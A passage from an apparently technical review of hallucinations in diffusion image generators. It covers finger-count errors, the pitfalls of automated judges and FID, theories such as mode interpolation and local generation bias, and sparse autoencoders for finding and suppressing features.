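Hands needed an extra step because the rule covers only images that are clear enough to count, and some generated hands are too blurred or deformed. One network filters out these hands, and a second counts the fingertips on the rest. Three annotators checked 500 images and found that the first network was right more than 96% of the time and the second more than 99%. The counter still accepts some hands that a person would reject, such as one with five digits, two of them thumbs.

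The table gives their results in percent. First-order and second-order solvers are both fast samplers, but second-order solvers follow the denoising path more accurately at each step. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the wrong counts divided by the share of hands that were fit to count.

| Sampler | Steps | ToyShape, wrong count | SimObject, wrong count | Hands, wrong count | Hands, unfit to count | Wrong count among countable hands |
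|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 25 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 15.8 |
| First-order | 50 | 2.8 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 15.8 |
| First-order | 100 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 16.3 |
| Second-order | 25 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 14.5 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Second-order | 50 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 7.2 | 17.2 |
| Second-order | 100 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 16.9 |
| Original DDPM sampler | 1,000 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

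More steps reduced counting errors for shapes and tabletop objects, but Fu and colleagues conclude that they tended to make counting worse for hands. The last column suggests a less surprising explanation for much of this. With more steps, fewer hands are too malformed to count, and some of the hands that become countable have the wrong number of fingers, so they are now recorded as counting errors. Among countable hands, the first-order solver's error rate is the same at 25 and 50 steps and only slightly higher at 100, while the second-order solver's rate rises slightly. The results still support a weaker but useful finding that, among the fast samplers, extra computation made hands look better without correcting the number of fingers.

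The original 1,000-step sampler did best on every measure, though more than one in ten of its hands still had the wrong number of fingers. The starting noise had a smaller effect. Starting from heavily noised real images instead of pure noise reduced ToyShape errors at 25 first-order steps from 3.5% to 2.4%, but barely changed the error rates for hands.

Fu and colleagues then generated 5,050 hands with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model whose training data they could not inspect. Some fingers are often hidden in real photographs, so the team counted only hands with six or more fingers as hallucinations. Solvers and step counts affected the results much as they had before.

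### A remedy that depends on the denominator

Simple shapes gave fewer errors than hands, so Fu and colleagues built a joint-diffusion model that draws a simple shape alongside each hand. It denoises two latent images together, one for the photograph and one for a mask marking the hand's area. The mask has no skin or shadows, so the number of fingers is easier to learn from it.

On RealHand, the rate of wrong counts fell at all six settings of the fast samplers. The smallest improvement was from 13.0% to 11.4%, and the largest from 16.0% to 9.7%, a reduction of about 40%. Ruined hands also became rarer. But the joint model was trained for 120,000 steps and the ordinary one for 80,000. Fu and colleagues explain that the enlarged model needed the extra time to adapt, but without an ordinary model trained for 120,000 steps, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the masks.

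The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are less encouraging. Fu and colleagues first trained the model on hands, then froze its middle layers and trained only the enlarged input and output layers. With 25 first-order steps, wrong counts fell from 33.6% to 28.4%, which they describe as promising. But the share of hands unfit to count rose from 0.6% to 9.5%, so total failures rose from 34.2% to 37.9%. Total failures also rose at the other five settings, and at 100 steps wrong counts increased too. A method can lower a hallucination rate by making some pictures too bad to judge, and readers can detect this only if researchers report both rates, as Fu and colleagues did.

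### Good-looking pictures with wrong details

Many papers on image generation report the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which is a measure of overall realism. It runs real and generated images through a network that was trained to classify photographs, and compares the two sets of features that come out:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, and r and g stand for real and generated images. A lower score is better. The formula uses only averages over whole sets of images, and an error such as a sixth finger may not shift them much.

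Fu and colleagues' results support this. Among the fast samplers, the setting with the best FID for hands (23.4, with 50 second-order steps) also had the highest rate of wrong finger counts. The joint-diffusion model cut that rate by 40%, but its FID worsened to 32.1. Across the sampler settings, the linear correlation between FID and wrong counts was positive for SimObject, negative for RealHand, and positive for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Fu and colleagues call the relationship weak, but "inconsistent" is more accurate, since a measure of general dependence that runs from 0 to 1 was 0.82, 0.74 and 0.47 on the three sets. None of these figures is precise, because they rest on only six combinations of fast solver and step count. FID is a poor guide to whether hands have five fingers, but a reasonable guide to whether they look like hands, since it tracked the share of ruined hands closely, with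 every correlation above 0.88.

Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) report a related finding in image restoration, where a model cleans up or sharpens a degraded picture. Their paper, *HalluGen*, examines three standard measures that compare a restored picture with the original: PSNR compares pixels, SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark, and LPIPS compares features from a neural network. In examples from industrial inspection and brain scans, all three gave better scores to sharp pictures with false details than to slightly blurred pictures with correct ones. Text-to-image researchers usually have no original to compare with, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that a measure can score a sharp, incorrect picture above a blurrier, correct one even when the right answer is available.

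### Do people agree with one another?

Researchers check automatic judges against people, so the reliability of the check is limited by how much people agree with each other. That agreement varies a great deal with the question. Hu and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.88 when annotators answered specific multiple-choice questions about a picture, and 0.67 when they rated how well the whole picture matched its prompt.

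The lowest figure comes from Kim and colleagues, who had two experts mark the hallucinated patches in 50 restored images. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.30. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would give. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement looks high. If most patches were clean and chance agreement was 80%, for instance, a kappa of 0.30 would mean that the experts agreed on 86% of patches. Marking exact locations in a restored image is harder than deciding whether a hand has six fingers, so the figure says little about counting. Unrequested content is probably closer to the difficult end, as Qin and colleagues' raters could not settle which extra objects were acceptable.

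Kim and colleagues solved this by planting the errors. Their program alters chosen patches of a brain scan during denoising to make them plausible but wrong, and records their locations. They produced 2,900 altered images and 1,450 unaltered reconstructions for comparison. Two experts who tried to tell planted errors from ordinary reconstructions were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The same idea could work for text-to-image models. A researcher could add an orange to pictures of apples and see how often the judge reports it.

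### Scores for newer generators

Among the more recent measurements are those of Qiao and colleagues, from November 2026. Their benchmark, InfiHall-Bench, has 411 prompts that combine several demands, such as an action, a spatial arrangement and a visible part of an object. A vision-language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, grades how well each picture meets them. On a scale of 0 to 100, the diffusion models scored as follows:

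- FLUX.1-dev: 67.1
- Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large: 64.0
- Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: 61.7
- PixArt-Σ: 51.8
- SDXL: 47.5

FLUX.1-dev did very well on the overall scene (92.9) and poorly on spatial relations (54.1).

These diffusion models are only reference points, because the benchmark mainly tests Infinity, a family of autoregressive models. The largest Infinity model scored 65.8, or 67.5 after extra training meant to reduce hallucinations. Ranking Infinity against FLUX would be unfair, since the instructions for writing the prompts called for ones likely to make Infinity fail. The scores are average grades, so a score of 67 doesn't mean that 33% of the pictures contain a hallucination.

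The closest figure to an actual rate for recent systems is still the 41% to 73% that Huang and colleagues report for over-realization, the error behind the coach's tiger. Their prompts were unusually hard, so the rate for ordinary prompts is presumably lower. Neither benchmark measures how often everyday pictures from a current generator contain unrequested objects.

### What judge errors do to a claimed reduction

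Suppose that 10% of a model's images really contain an unrequested object. The judge reports 80% of these (its sensitivity, s) and also wrongly reports 10% of the clean images (its false-positive rate, f). If p is the true rate, the measured rate is

m = s · p + f · (1 − p)

This gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 17%. More than half of the reported images are clean.

If an edit inside the model halves the true rate to 5%, the measured rate falls from 17% to 0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 13.5%, so a 50% reduction looks like a 21% reduction. Even an edit that eliminated hallucination would leave the measured rate at 10%.

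The difference also becomes harder to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 independent images from each version of the model, a perfect judge would measure a drop of 5 percentage points, more than four times its standard error. The imperfect judge would measure a drop of 3.5 points, only about twice its standard error. With 200 images from each version, the imperfect judge's results would often show no convincing difference.

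If s and f are known, the true rate can be recovered from the measured one:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

For the edited model this gives (0.135 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 5%, which is the true rate. But the correction depends on knowing the error rates accurately. If a researcher believed the false-positive rate was 8% when it was 10%, the estimate for the edited model would be 7.6%, and a true halving would look like a reduction of about 39%.

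A more serious problem arises if the edit changes the judge's accuracy. An edit might remove no unrequested objects but blur the pictures, so that the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. The measured rate would then drop from 17% to 15%, and the edit would appear to have removed 12% of the hallucinations. To guard against this, researchers can have people label a random sample of pictures from both versions of the model, without knowing which version produced each picture, and then estimate s and f separately for each version.

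## Why do diffusion models add content nobody requested or draw things that cannot exist?

A model that learned the distribution of its training images perfectly would never draw a six-fingered hand if none of those images showed one. But it would still sometimes add a rider when the prompt was only "a horse", because many photographs of horses include riders and their captions don't always mention them. An impossible hand is therefore a sign of an error in learning or sampling, but a model may add an unrequested rider because it learned its data well.

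The two kinds of error have separate literatures. Researchers have studied impossible images mostly in small models that take no prompt, and unrequested content in text-to-image models.

### Landing between clusters

The best-known explanation for impossible images is what Aithal and colleagues call mode interpolation. Training data often form separate clusters, or modes, with nothing in between. A diffusion model can generate a sample that falls between two modes and so belongs to neither.

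In one simple experiment, researchers trained a 1,000-step diffusion model on single numbers instead of images. The 50,000 training numbers came from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A perfect model would produce a number more than six standard deviations from the nearest centre about once in 500 million samples. In 100 million samples, the trained model repeatedly produced such numbers in the gaps between the curves.

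The trouble lies in the score, the arrow that tells the sampler which way to move. Between the first two clusters, with almost no noise left, the exact score is very nearly

score(x) = (m(x) − x) / 0.0025, where m(x) = 1 + 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 1.5)/0.0025))

Here m(x) is an average of the two centres, weighted by how likely each is to be the source of x. At x = 1.49 the score is about −189, which points towards 1. At x = 1.51 it is about +189, which points towards 2, so the direction reverses within a distance of 0.02.

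Neural networks tend to smooth a jump like this into a gentle slope. The arrows near 1.5 are then too short, and sampling may end before a point there reaches either cluster. Aithal and colleagues compared the learned score with the exact one and found this smoothing, particularly over the last 20 steps. When they ran the sampler with the exact score, no samples landed in the gaps. This is the paper's most persuasive result, because it shows that replacing the learned score is enough to remove the error.

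More training data and more denoising steps each reduced the number of stray samples. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 left far fewer samples in the widened gap. In a two-dimensional version with 25 clusters on a grid, stray samples appeared between adjacent clusters but not between diagonal ones.

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, made the score smoother on purpose. They penalized large network weights, and separately used less training data. Both changes produced a smoother score and more samples between clusters. They also derived a lower bound on the density that a model assigns to a point x outside the data:

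p_θ(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

C is the lowest density at the edge of the nearest data-rich region, δ is the distance to that region, S is the maximum size of the score, and L is the maximum rate at which the score can change. If S and L are small, the model must place some probability outside the data-rich regions. A large L allows the density there to be lower but doesn't guarantee it. On hand images, Bhosale and colleagues found that errors in the score accounted for 44% of the variation in hallucinations (R² = 0.44). This only partly supports the explanation, because a score can be wrong without being too smooth.

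The choice of sampler also matters. The score is zero exactly halfway between two equal clusters, because their pulls cancel. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) argues that DDIM, a common sampler that adds no fresh noise, can get stuck near this midpoint, whereas the random noise in the original sampler, DDPM, helps samples escape. This fits the counting results of Fu and colleagues, in which DDPM made the fewest errors. However, DDPM also took at least ten times as many steps as the other samplers, so we can't tell from their comparison how much the noise contributed.

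### From numbers to hands

When Aithal and colleagues trained a model on pictures of triangles, squares and pentagons, about 5% of the generated images wrongly repeated a shape. Blending an image of a square at the top with one of a square at the bottom, pixel by pixel, would produce two faint squares, but the model drew two solid ones. They concluded that the blending happens in the network's activations. They plotted activations from the narrowest point of the U-Net using t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together when reducing many dimensions to two. Images with a square at the top and images with a square at the bottom formed separate regions, and images with both lay in between.

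The claim that this "concretely confirms" interpolation in the activations is too strong. t-SNE can distort the distances between groups. An image with both squares also resembles each group, so it might well fall between them whatever caused the error.

Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a plain white background, and it still drew some hands with six to eight fingers. So the extra fingers can't be fully explained by the popular theory that models struggle because hands in ordinary photographs are small and often half hidden behind other objects. The researchers treat the extra finger as analogous to the extra square, but the experiment doesn't show that mode interpolation causes it. Their decisive test requires the exact score, which nobody knows for hands, so they couldn't repeat it.

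Interpolation also isn't always a mistake. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that users sometimes want models to blend attributes in ways that don't appear in the training data. Drawing an avocado-shaped armchair may depend on the same ability that produces an unwanted second square.

### A filter based on indecision

If a sample is stuck between clusters, small movements should produce large changes in the network's estimate of the finished image, x̂₀. Aithal and colleagues turned this idea into a filter. They record the estimate at each step in a chosen window and calculate its variance:

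Hal(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (x̂₀⁽ⁱ⁾ − mean of x̂₀)²

Here n is the number of steps in the window. A high value suggests a hallucination. The results were as follows:

| Data | Hallucinations removed | Sound samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Two-dimensional clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The value of such a filter depends on how common the errors are. At a 5% error rate, the shapes filter would discard as many correct images as hallucinated ones. For hands, Aithal and colleagues labelled 88 images with five fingers and 40 with too many or too few. At the reported rates, filtering would cut the share of wrong hands from 31% to about 10%, but it would also discard about 17 of the 88 five-fingered hands.

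### Correct letters in impossible strings

A generated road sign may have well-formed letters that don't spell anything. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, argue that the network denoises each part of the image mostly from the pixels nearby. The network can therefore draw each letter correctly without coordinating it with the others.

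In one experiment, researchers trained a U-Net on images of 16 brackets, with an even number of left brackets and an even number of right ones. Any 15 of the brackets determine the last one, but 14 reveal nothing about either of the other two. The U-Net soon drew clear brackets, but about half of its images broke the rule, the same rate as if each bracket had been chosen at random. With eight brackets, the network eventually memorized training images, yet 25% of its output still broke the rule.

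Lu and colleagues also tried strings in which the brackets pair up properly, as they do in algebra. The network learned this rule, although it looks harder. Brackets in these strings are strongly correlated, so even a few provide useful information about the rest. The contrast is good evidence that the difficulty depends more on how the information is spread across the image than on the number of symbols.

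To measure how local the denoising is, they introduced the Local Dependency Ratio, or LDR. The calculation takes one region R, such as a single letter, and measures how much the network's output there changes in response to a small change in each input pixel:

LDR = average of ‖J_RR‖² / ‖J_R‖²

J_R contains the sensitivities of the region's output to the whole input, and J_RR contains only those to pixels inside the region. A ratio of 1 means the rest of the image has no effect on R.

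They applied this to images of four handwritten digits in which the top pair and the bottom pair have the same sum. The U-Net's ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training, and only 20.6% of its images satisfied the rule. A diffusion transformer's ratio also started high, but it fell between 30,000 and 50,000 training iterations, as the share of correct images rose rapidly towards 90%.

The transformer had mostly memorized the combinations in its training set and hadn't learned to add. Lu and colleagues had kept 200 of the 670 valid combinations out of that set, and fewer than 0.5% of the transformer's images showed one of those 200. Digits chosen uniformly at random would show one 2% of the time.

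A transformer can link distant parts of an image, so its design doesn't force it to work locally. Lu and colleagues trace the problem to training. They prove that training a simple two-layer network from small initial weights drives the LDR close to 1 when every pair of symbols in the data is independent. If the LDR reaches exactly 1, training can't lower it. Real spelling breaks the independence assumption, since a "q" in English almost always precedes a "u". Even so, models trained on 1,000 English words or 1,000 Chinese characters produced nonsense for a time before they memorized the data.

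Researchers disagree about where this locality comes from. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion*, describe earlier work that attributed it to the network's design and newer work that attributes it to correlations in the training data. They attribute inconsistent images to models learning too many accidental correlations from limited data. Lu and colleagues are instead concerned about real relationships that the model fails to learn, though a model could have both problems.

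Evidence from large text-to-image models is limited. Lu and colleagues estimated the LDR for the prompt "A blackboard with formulas" at five points in a 50-step run. FLUX.1-dev scored between 0.80 and 0.93. Stable Diffusion 3.5 began at 0.97 and fell to 0.45, a drop they could not explain. Some of the high values would occur whatever the model had learned about text. When an image is almost pure noise, the best estimate of its noise is the image itself, so the ratio is close to 1. The prompt also didn't specify the text to draw, so the figures don't show whether the ratio is lower when the model spells correctly.

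Local generation could plausibly also produce six-fingered hands, since each finger may look right even when the number of fingers is wrong. Lu and colleagues suggest that their findings extend beyond text, but they didn't test hands.

### Too many ways to vary

Sobieski and colleagues study the geometry of the images a model can produce. A point on a sheet of paper can move in only two independent directions without leaving the sheet, even though the room around it has three dimensions. Similarly, an image of a hand has thousands of pixel values but can change in far fewer independent ways and still show a hand. The number of independent directions in which an image can change slightly and remain a possible output is its local intrinsic dimension, or LID. They propose that hallucinations occur where the model's outputs can vary in extra directions that real images cannot, such as the number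 of fingers on a hand.

The model's own denoising error provides an estimate of LID. Add a little noise ε to a finished image and have the network predict it:

LID ≈ average of ‖ε − ε_θ‖²

The network can easily identify noise that pushes an image off the "sheet" of plausible images, but it can't detect noise that moves the image along the sheet, because the result is another plausible image. Each of these undetectable directions adds about 1 to the squared error, so the total roughly equals the number of such directions.

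Sobieski and colleagues also measured what they call local manifold instability by making 32 small changes to each image's starting noise and seeing how far the resulting images spread out. On 128 generated hands, LID separated malformed hands from sound ones better than either instability or Aithal and colleagues' trajectory variance. The results on other data were much weaker. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated image scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one (0.5 for guessing).

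| Images | Trajectory variance | Instability | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Human faces | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Shapes | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

These scores are poor, even though Sobieski and colleagues chose separate settings for each dataset. LID may be a good diagnosis for hands on a plain background, but it isn't a general detector of hallucinations.

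The last row also casts doubt on the earlier filter. Removing 95% of hallucinated shapes while keeping 95% of sound ones implies an area of at least 0.90, yet Sobieski and colleagues measured 0.58 for trajectory variance on a similar dataset. Their model made errors in 26% of images instead of 5% and used 250 steps instead of 1,000, and they also counted shapes in the wrong column as errors. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, but a filter that sensitive to them would be hard to rely on.

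A high LID could be a symptom of a bad image or part of its cause. Intrinsic Quenching, a correction that lowers LID during generation, reduced malformed hands, which is evidence that high LID is part of the cause. But the correction also pushes samples towards the peaks of the learned distribution, so its success is equally good evidence that mode interpolation is the cause.

Sobieski and colleagues couldn't find one setting of the correction that worked for every malformed hand in SDXL. They suspect that a normal hand in front of a patterned background can have the same LID as a six-fingered hand in front of a plain background.

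### Why a horse comes with a rider

None of this is needed to explain why a model adds a rider that nobody requested. Kasaei and Rohban attribute such additions to the model's "internal priors", but they don't test where those priors come from. *CUPID* (2024), which presents a method for exploring SDXL's output, gives a more specific account, in which a text-to-image model tends to produce images that both fit the prompt and are typical of its training data, and typical images contain objects that the prompt doesn't mention.

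If 30% of the training images captioned "a horse" show a rider, an accurate model will draw a rider for that prompt 30% of the time. That share depends on how people write captions as well as on what they photograph. If people always mentioned riders, the caption "a horse" would appear only with riderless horses, and an accurate model would not draw a rider for that prompt, however common riders were in the photographs.

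People do tend to leave out whatever seems obvious. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, studied the consequences with 720,000 images from 12 text-to-image models. GPT-4o answered questions about details that the prompts had left open, such as the shape of a cookie. For each detail, they calculated

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

where pᵢ is the share of images with answer i and K is the number of possible answers. The result is 0 if every image is the same and 1 if all the answers are equally common. The average was 0.57, and in one case 98% of the cookies were round. Rassin and colleagues trace this uniformity partly to training captions that don't mention such details. Larger models tended to be less diverse (a correlation of −0.7), so simply building bigger models is unlikely to help.

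In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) studied a model whose training data they knew, and found a correlation of 0.85 between the diversity of its training images and the diversity of the pictures it drew from plain prompts. This is strong evidence that defaults follow the data, although nobody changed the data to see whether the defaults would change too. This study and the one by Rassin and colleagues mainly concern attributes such as colour and shape. Rassin and colleagues also checked whether a person appeared alone or with others, which is close to the case of the rider, but neither team counted unrequested objects in general.

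*Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) provides more direct evidence for objects. Its attention maps suggest that the vectors for words in the prompt carry associations from training, which lead the model to draw things the prompt doesn't mention. The same associations can interfere with a request. Models often fail when a prompt combines things that rarely occur together, and *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that models usually imitate combinations from their training data. Co-occurrence may therefore cause some omissions as well as some additions.

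### What guidance does to the rider

Classifier-free guidance could make unrequested content more common or less common. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) explains guidance as giving extra weight to images for which the prompt is a likely caption:

p̃(x) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)ˢ

Here c is the prompt and s is the guidance scale. To apply this to horses, treat all pictures with riders as alike and all pictures without riders as alike. The odds of getting a rider are then

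(N₁ / N₀) · (q₁ / q₀)ˢ

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of training pictures with and without a rider, and q₁ and q₀ are the chances that each kind has the caption "a horse".

Suppose pictures of horses with and without riders are equally common, but "a horse" is the caption for 10% of the riderless pictures and only 5% of those with riders, because people often mention a rider. Given the prompt "a horse", a third of the generated horses have riders without extra guidance (s = 1), compared with about 0.55% at the common setting of s = 7.5.

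Now suppose half of party pictures contain balloons, and the caption "a birthday party" is twice as likely when they do. Balloons then appear in 67% of images at s = 1 and in 99.4% at s = 7.5. So guidance should suppress an object that people would normally mention and make an object too common if it makes the caption more fitting.

The numbers are invented, and real guidance follows the formula only approximately. But the prediction is easy to test by counting riders and balloons in images generated from the same seeds at several guidance scales.

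When a prompt is vague, these associations determine more of the image. A longer prompt can help, but "a horse without a rider" may not, since Teotia and colleagues list negation among the models' failures. They also found that some attributes appeared with plain prompts but rarely when explicitly requested. Closed refrigerators were among the unexpected failures, perhaps because few people would write "closed" in a caption.

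### Could one internal feature be responsible?

The evidence for the explanations of impossible images comes mostly from small models that don't take prompts. The main exceptions are Lu and colleagues' LDR estimates and a small test on SDXL by Sobieski and colleagues, who used a single prompt chosen because it produced bad hands. It is still unknown whether a sixth finger in FLUX has the same cause as one in a model trained only on hands.

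The cause of an error affects whether editing a feature can correct it. A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to be active when a particular property is present. If local generation produces a misspelled sign, each letter may be fine, and the fault is a missing connection between the letters, which setting a feature to zero can't supply.

With mode interpolation, the extra square may come from two ordinary features being active together, one for a high square and one for a low square. Turning off either feature everywhere would also remove squares from correct images, so an edit would have to depend on whether both are active. If the problem is extra dimensions, one direction might be useful for hands on a white background, but the SDXL results suggest that a single direction for all malformed hands is unlikely.

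The unrequested rider is the most promising target for feature-level methods. Riders are common in photographs, so a model that draws them well probably has one or more features that represent them. Turning those features down could remove unrequested riders, but it would also remove the ones users ask for.

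## How does a sparse autoencoder find a feature, and how is the feature turned down?

To stop a model from adding riders to horses, a researcher first has to find where the network represents riders. A single neuron is usually not specific enough, because one that responds to riders also responds to unrelated things, and switching it off would affect them all. A neuron here means one of the numbers in an activation, and the main blocks of SDXL-Turbo have 1,280 of them at each image position.

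### Why one neuron responds to several things

The standard explanation is superposition. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) explains that a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space. The directions can't all be at right angles, so the properties interfere. The interference is manageable when only a few properties are present at once, and a single patch of a picture shows very few of the things a model can draw.

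A space with many dimensions can hold many nearly perpendicular directions. The dot product of two directions of length 1 is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Surkov and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a space of d dimensions has room for at least exp(dε²/8) directions, no two of which have a dot product above ε. For d = 1,280 and ε = 0.3, that is about 1.8 million directions.

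A network with only two neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose it represents "horse" by the direction d₁ = (1, 0) and "rider" by d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A position with 2 units of horse and 1.5 units of rider has the activation

2 d₁ + 1.5 d₂ = (2.9, 1.2)

The first neuron's activation is 2.9, of which 2.0 comes from the horse and 0.9 from the rider. Setting the neuron to zero would remove the horse and part of the rider.

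The dot product of (2.9, 1.2) with d₂ is 2.7 instead of the rider's actual amount, 1.5, because the horse direction overlaps with the rider direction. Using the weights (0, 1.25) in the dot product gives the correct 1.5 for the rider, and using (1, −0.75) gives the correct 2 for the horse. With thousands of directions and only 1,280 neurons, no fixed set of weights can recover every amount exactly, but a good approximation is possible when only a few directions are active.

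### How the autoencoder learns directions

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions and the weights for reading them at the same time. Most researchers who study image models use the TopK version, which in its simplest form is

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is an activation and b is a learned offset. The first line is the encoder, which computes one number per feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the k features that remain. Each column of W_dec is the direction dᵢ of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is b plus a sum of k directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation zᵢ.

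Training adjusts both sets of weights to reduce

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, explained below, deals with features that have stopped activating. Training on these terms teaches the autoencoder a set of directions from which it can rebuild each activation using only a few. Neither term refers to horses, riders or any other concept, but researchers hope that the directions match things people would recognise.

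Surkov and colleagues ran SDXL-Turbo on 1.5 million captions and recorded activations at 256 image positions for each, which gave 384 million activations per block. Each activation was a separate training example that didn't include its position in the image. Their best autoencoders had 5,120 features, four times the number of neurons, and the number active at once (k) was 160. Raising k always improved the reconstruction, but it can also make individual features harder to interpret.

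*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder variant called BatchTopK, which during training spreads a fixed total of active features over a batch of activations. The autoencoders used more features in the middle of pictures than at the edges, probably because most of the content is in the middle.

To test whether the learned features are more specific than neurons, Surkov and colleagues took ten pictures that strongly activated each feature and measured how similar the pictures were to one another. In one block, the average similarity was 0.76 for autoencoder features and 0.65 for neurons. Random pictures scored 0.57, and pictures made from the same prompt scored 0.89. The features are therefore clearly more specific than neurons, but they are still far from each representing a single recognisable thing.

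People or vision-language models then name a feature from the pictures that activate it most. GPT-4o's captions for features in that block included "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Groups of people in collective settings". Surkov and colleagues found its captions unsatisfactory for the other blocks they studied, whose features had subtler effects.

### Features that never activate

A feature that TopK never selects has no effect on the reconstruction, so training to reduce the reconstruction error doesn't change it. Researchers call such features dead. Surkov and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed inactive for 10 million training examples.

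The auxiliary loss is meant to bring these features back into use. As Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, describe it, training takes the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, e = x − x̂, and rebuilds it from the dead features alone. If ê is the result, then

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

This trains the dead features to capture what the active ones miss. Surkov and colleagues had no dead features left at the end of training.

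The auxiliary loss wasn't enough for FLUX.1, a much larger diffusion transformer. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) found that over 99% of features died with or without the auxiliary loss. A few dozen directions held most of the variance in FLUX.1's activations, and the surviving features represented those directions. The team therefore whitened the activations first, rotating them so that the components were uncorrelated and then giving each component a mean of zero and a variance of one. The share of dead features fell below 30%. Rescaling without the rotation worked about as well.

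The FLUX.1 results also show why a good reconstruction is weak evidence of a good autoencoder. The autoencoders with over 99% dead features could still explain more than 60% of the variance. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case among the 150 autoencoders it compared, where one explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. That leaves very few features to search for one that represents riders.

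### Where to put the autoencoder

The earliest possible place is the text encoder, before denoising begins. Kim and Ghadiyaram trained an autoencoder on the tenth of the twelve layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. To suppress a concept, the user describes it in words, and the software runs that description through the autoencoder and adds the result to the prompt's own vectors:

x′ = x + W_dec (λ · z_c)

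where z_c contains the features of the description and λ is negative. The user doesn't have to look for individual features. Kim and Ghadiyaram also point out that many image models share a few text encoders, so one autoencoder can serve several models.

The text encoder is a less natural place to correct unrequested content, because the rider isn't in the prompt. An edit there could still help if the vector for "horse" carries an association with riders, as the attention maps described earlier suggest it might. But text vectors don't correspond to positions in the image, so the edit can't be confined to the patch where a rider is forming.

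Cywiński and Deja placed their autoencoders inside the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5, after two of the cross-attention blocks. They chose one block for objects and the next for artistic styles because these worked best in their tests. They wanted to suppress objects and styles even when the prompt requested them, a task called concept erasure.

Yeung and colleagues used the U-Net's bottleneck, its narrowest point. Like Surkov and colleagues, they recorded a block's update (its output minus its input), which isolates what that block contributes. Shabalin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues instead recorded the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to.

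Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, so the choice of layer is less obvious. Shabalin and colleagues concentrated on layer 18 of FLUX.1, about halfway through the model's parameters. Surkov and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on that layer, after finding through several kinds of intervention that it strongly affected the picture. In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) avoided the choice by training an autoencoder for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α. Xu and colleagues covered five layers in each of two fast transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt.

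| Site | Model | Denoising steps used in training | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and others | None | Kim and Ghadiyaram |
| U-Net cross-attention blocks | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | All 50 | Cywiński and Deja |
| U-Net cross-attention blocks | SDXL-Turbo | The only step | Surkov and colleagues |
| U-Net bottleneck | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 of 50, joined together | Yeung and colleagues |
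| Selected transformer layers | FLUX.1 Schnell | Mostly one-step runs | Shabalin and colleagues |
| Every transformer layer | PixArt-α | Many, with the step number as an input | Huang and colleagues |
| Five transformer layers | SANA-Sprint, Nitro-1-PixArt | The only step | Xu and colleagues |

### Features that change from step to step

An autoencoder has to work on activations from both early steps, when the picture is almost pure noise, and late steps, when it is nearly finished, even though these activations differ.

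The simplest solution is to ignore the differences between denoising steps. Cywiński and Deja trained their autoencoders on activations from all 50 steps together, and the autoencoders also worked on runs of 100 steps. Surkov and colleagues trained only on one-step runs, but their autoencoders gave good reconstructions for SDXL-Turbo's four-step runs and for ordinary SDXL, a different model. After the first few steps, the active features stayed mostly the same until the end.

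TIDE gives the autoencoder information about the current step. Before encoding, it rescales and shifts the activation,

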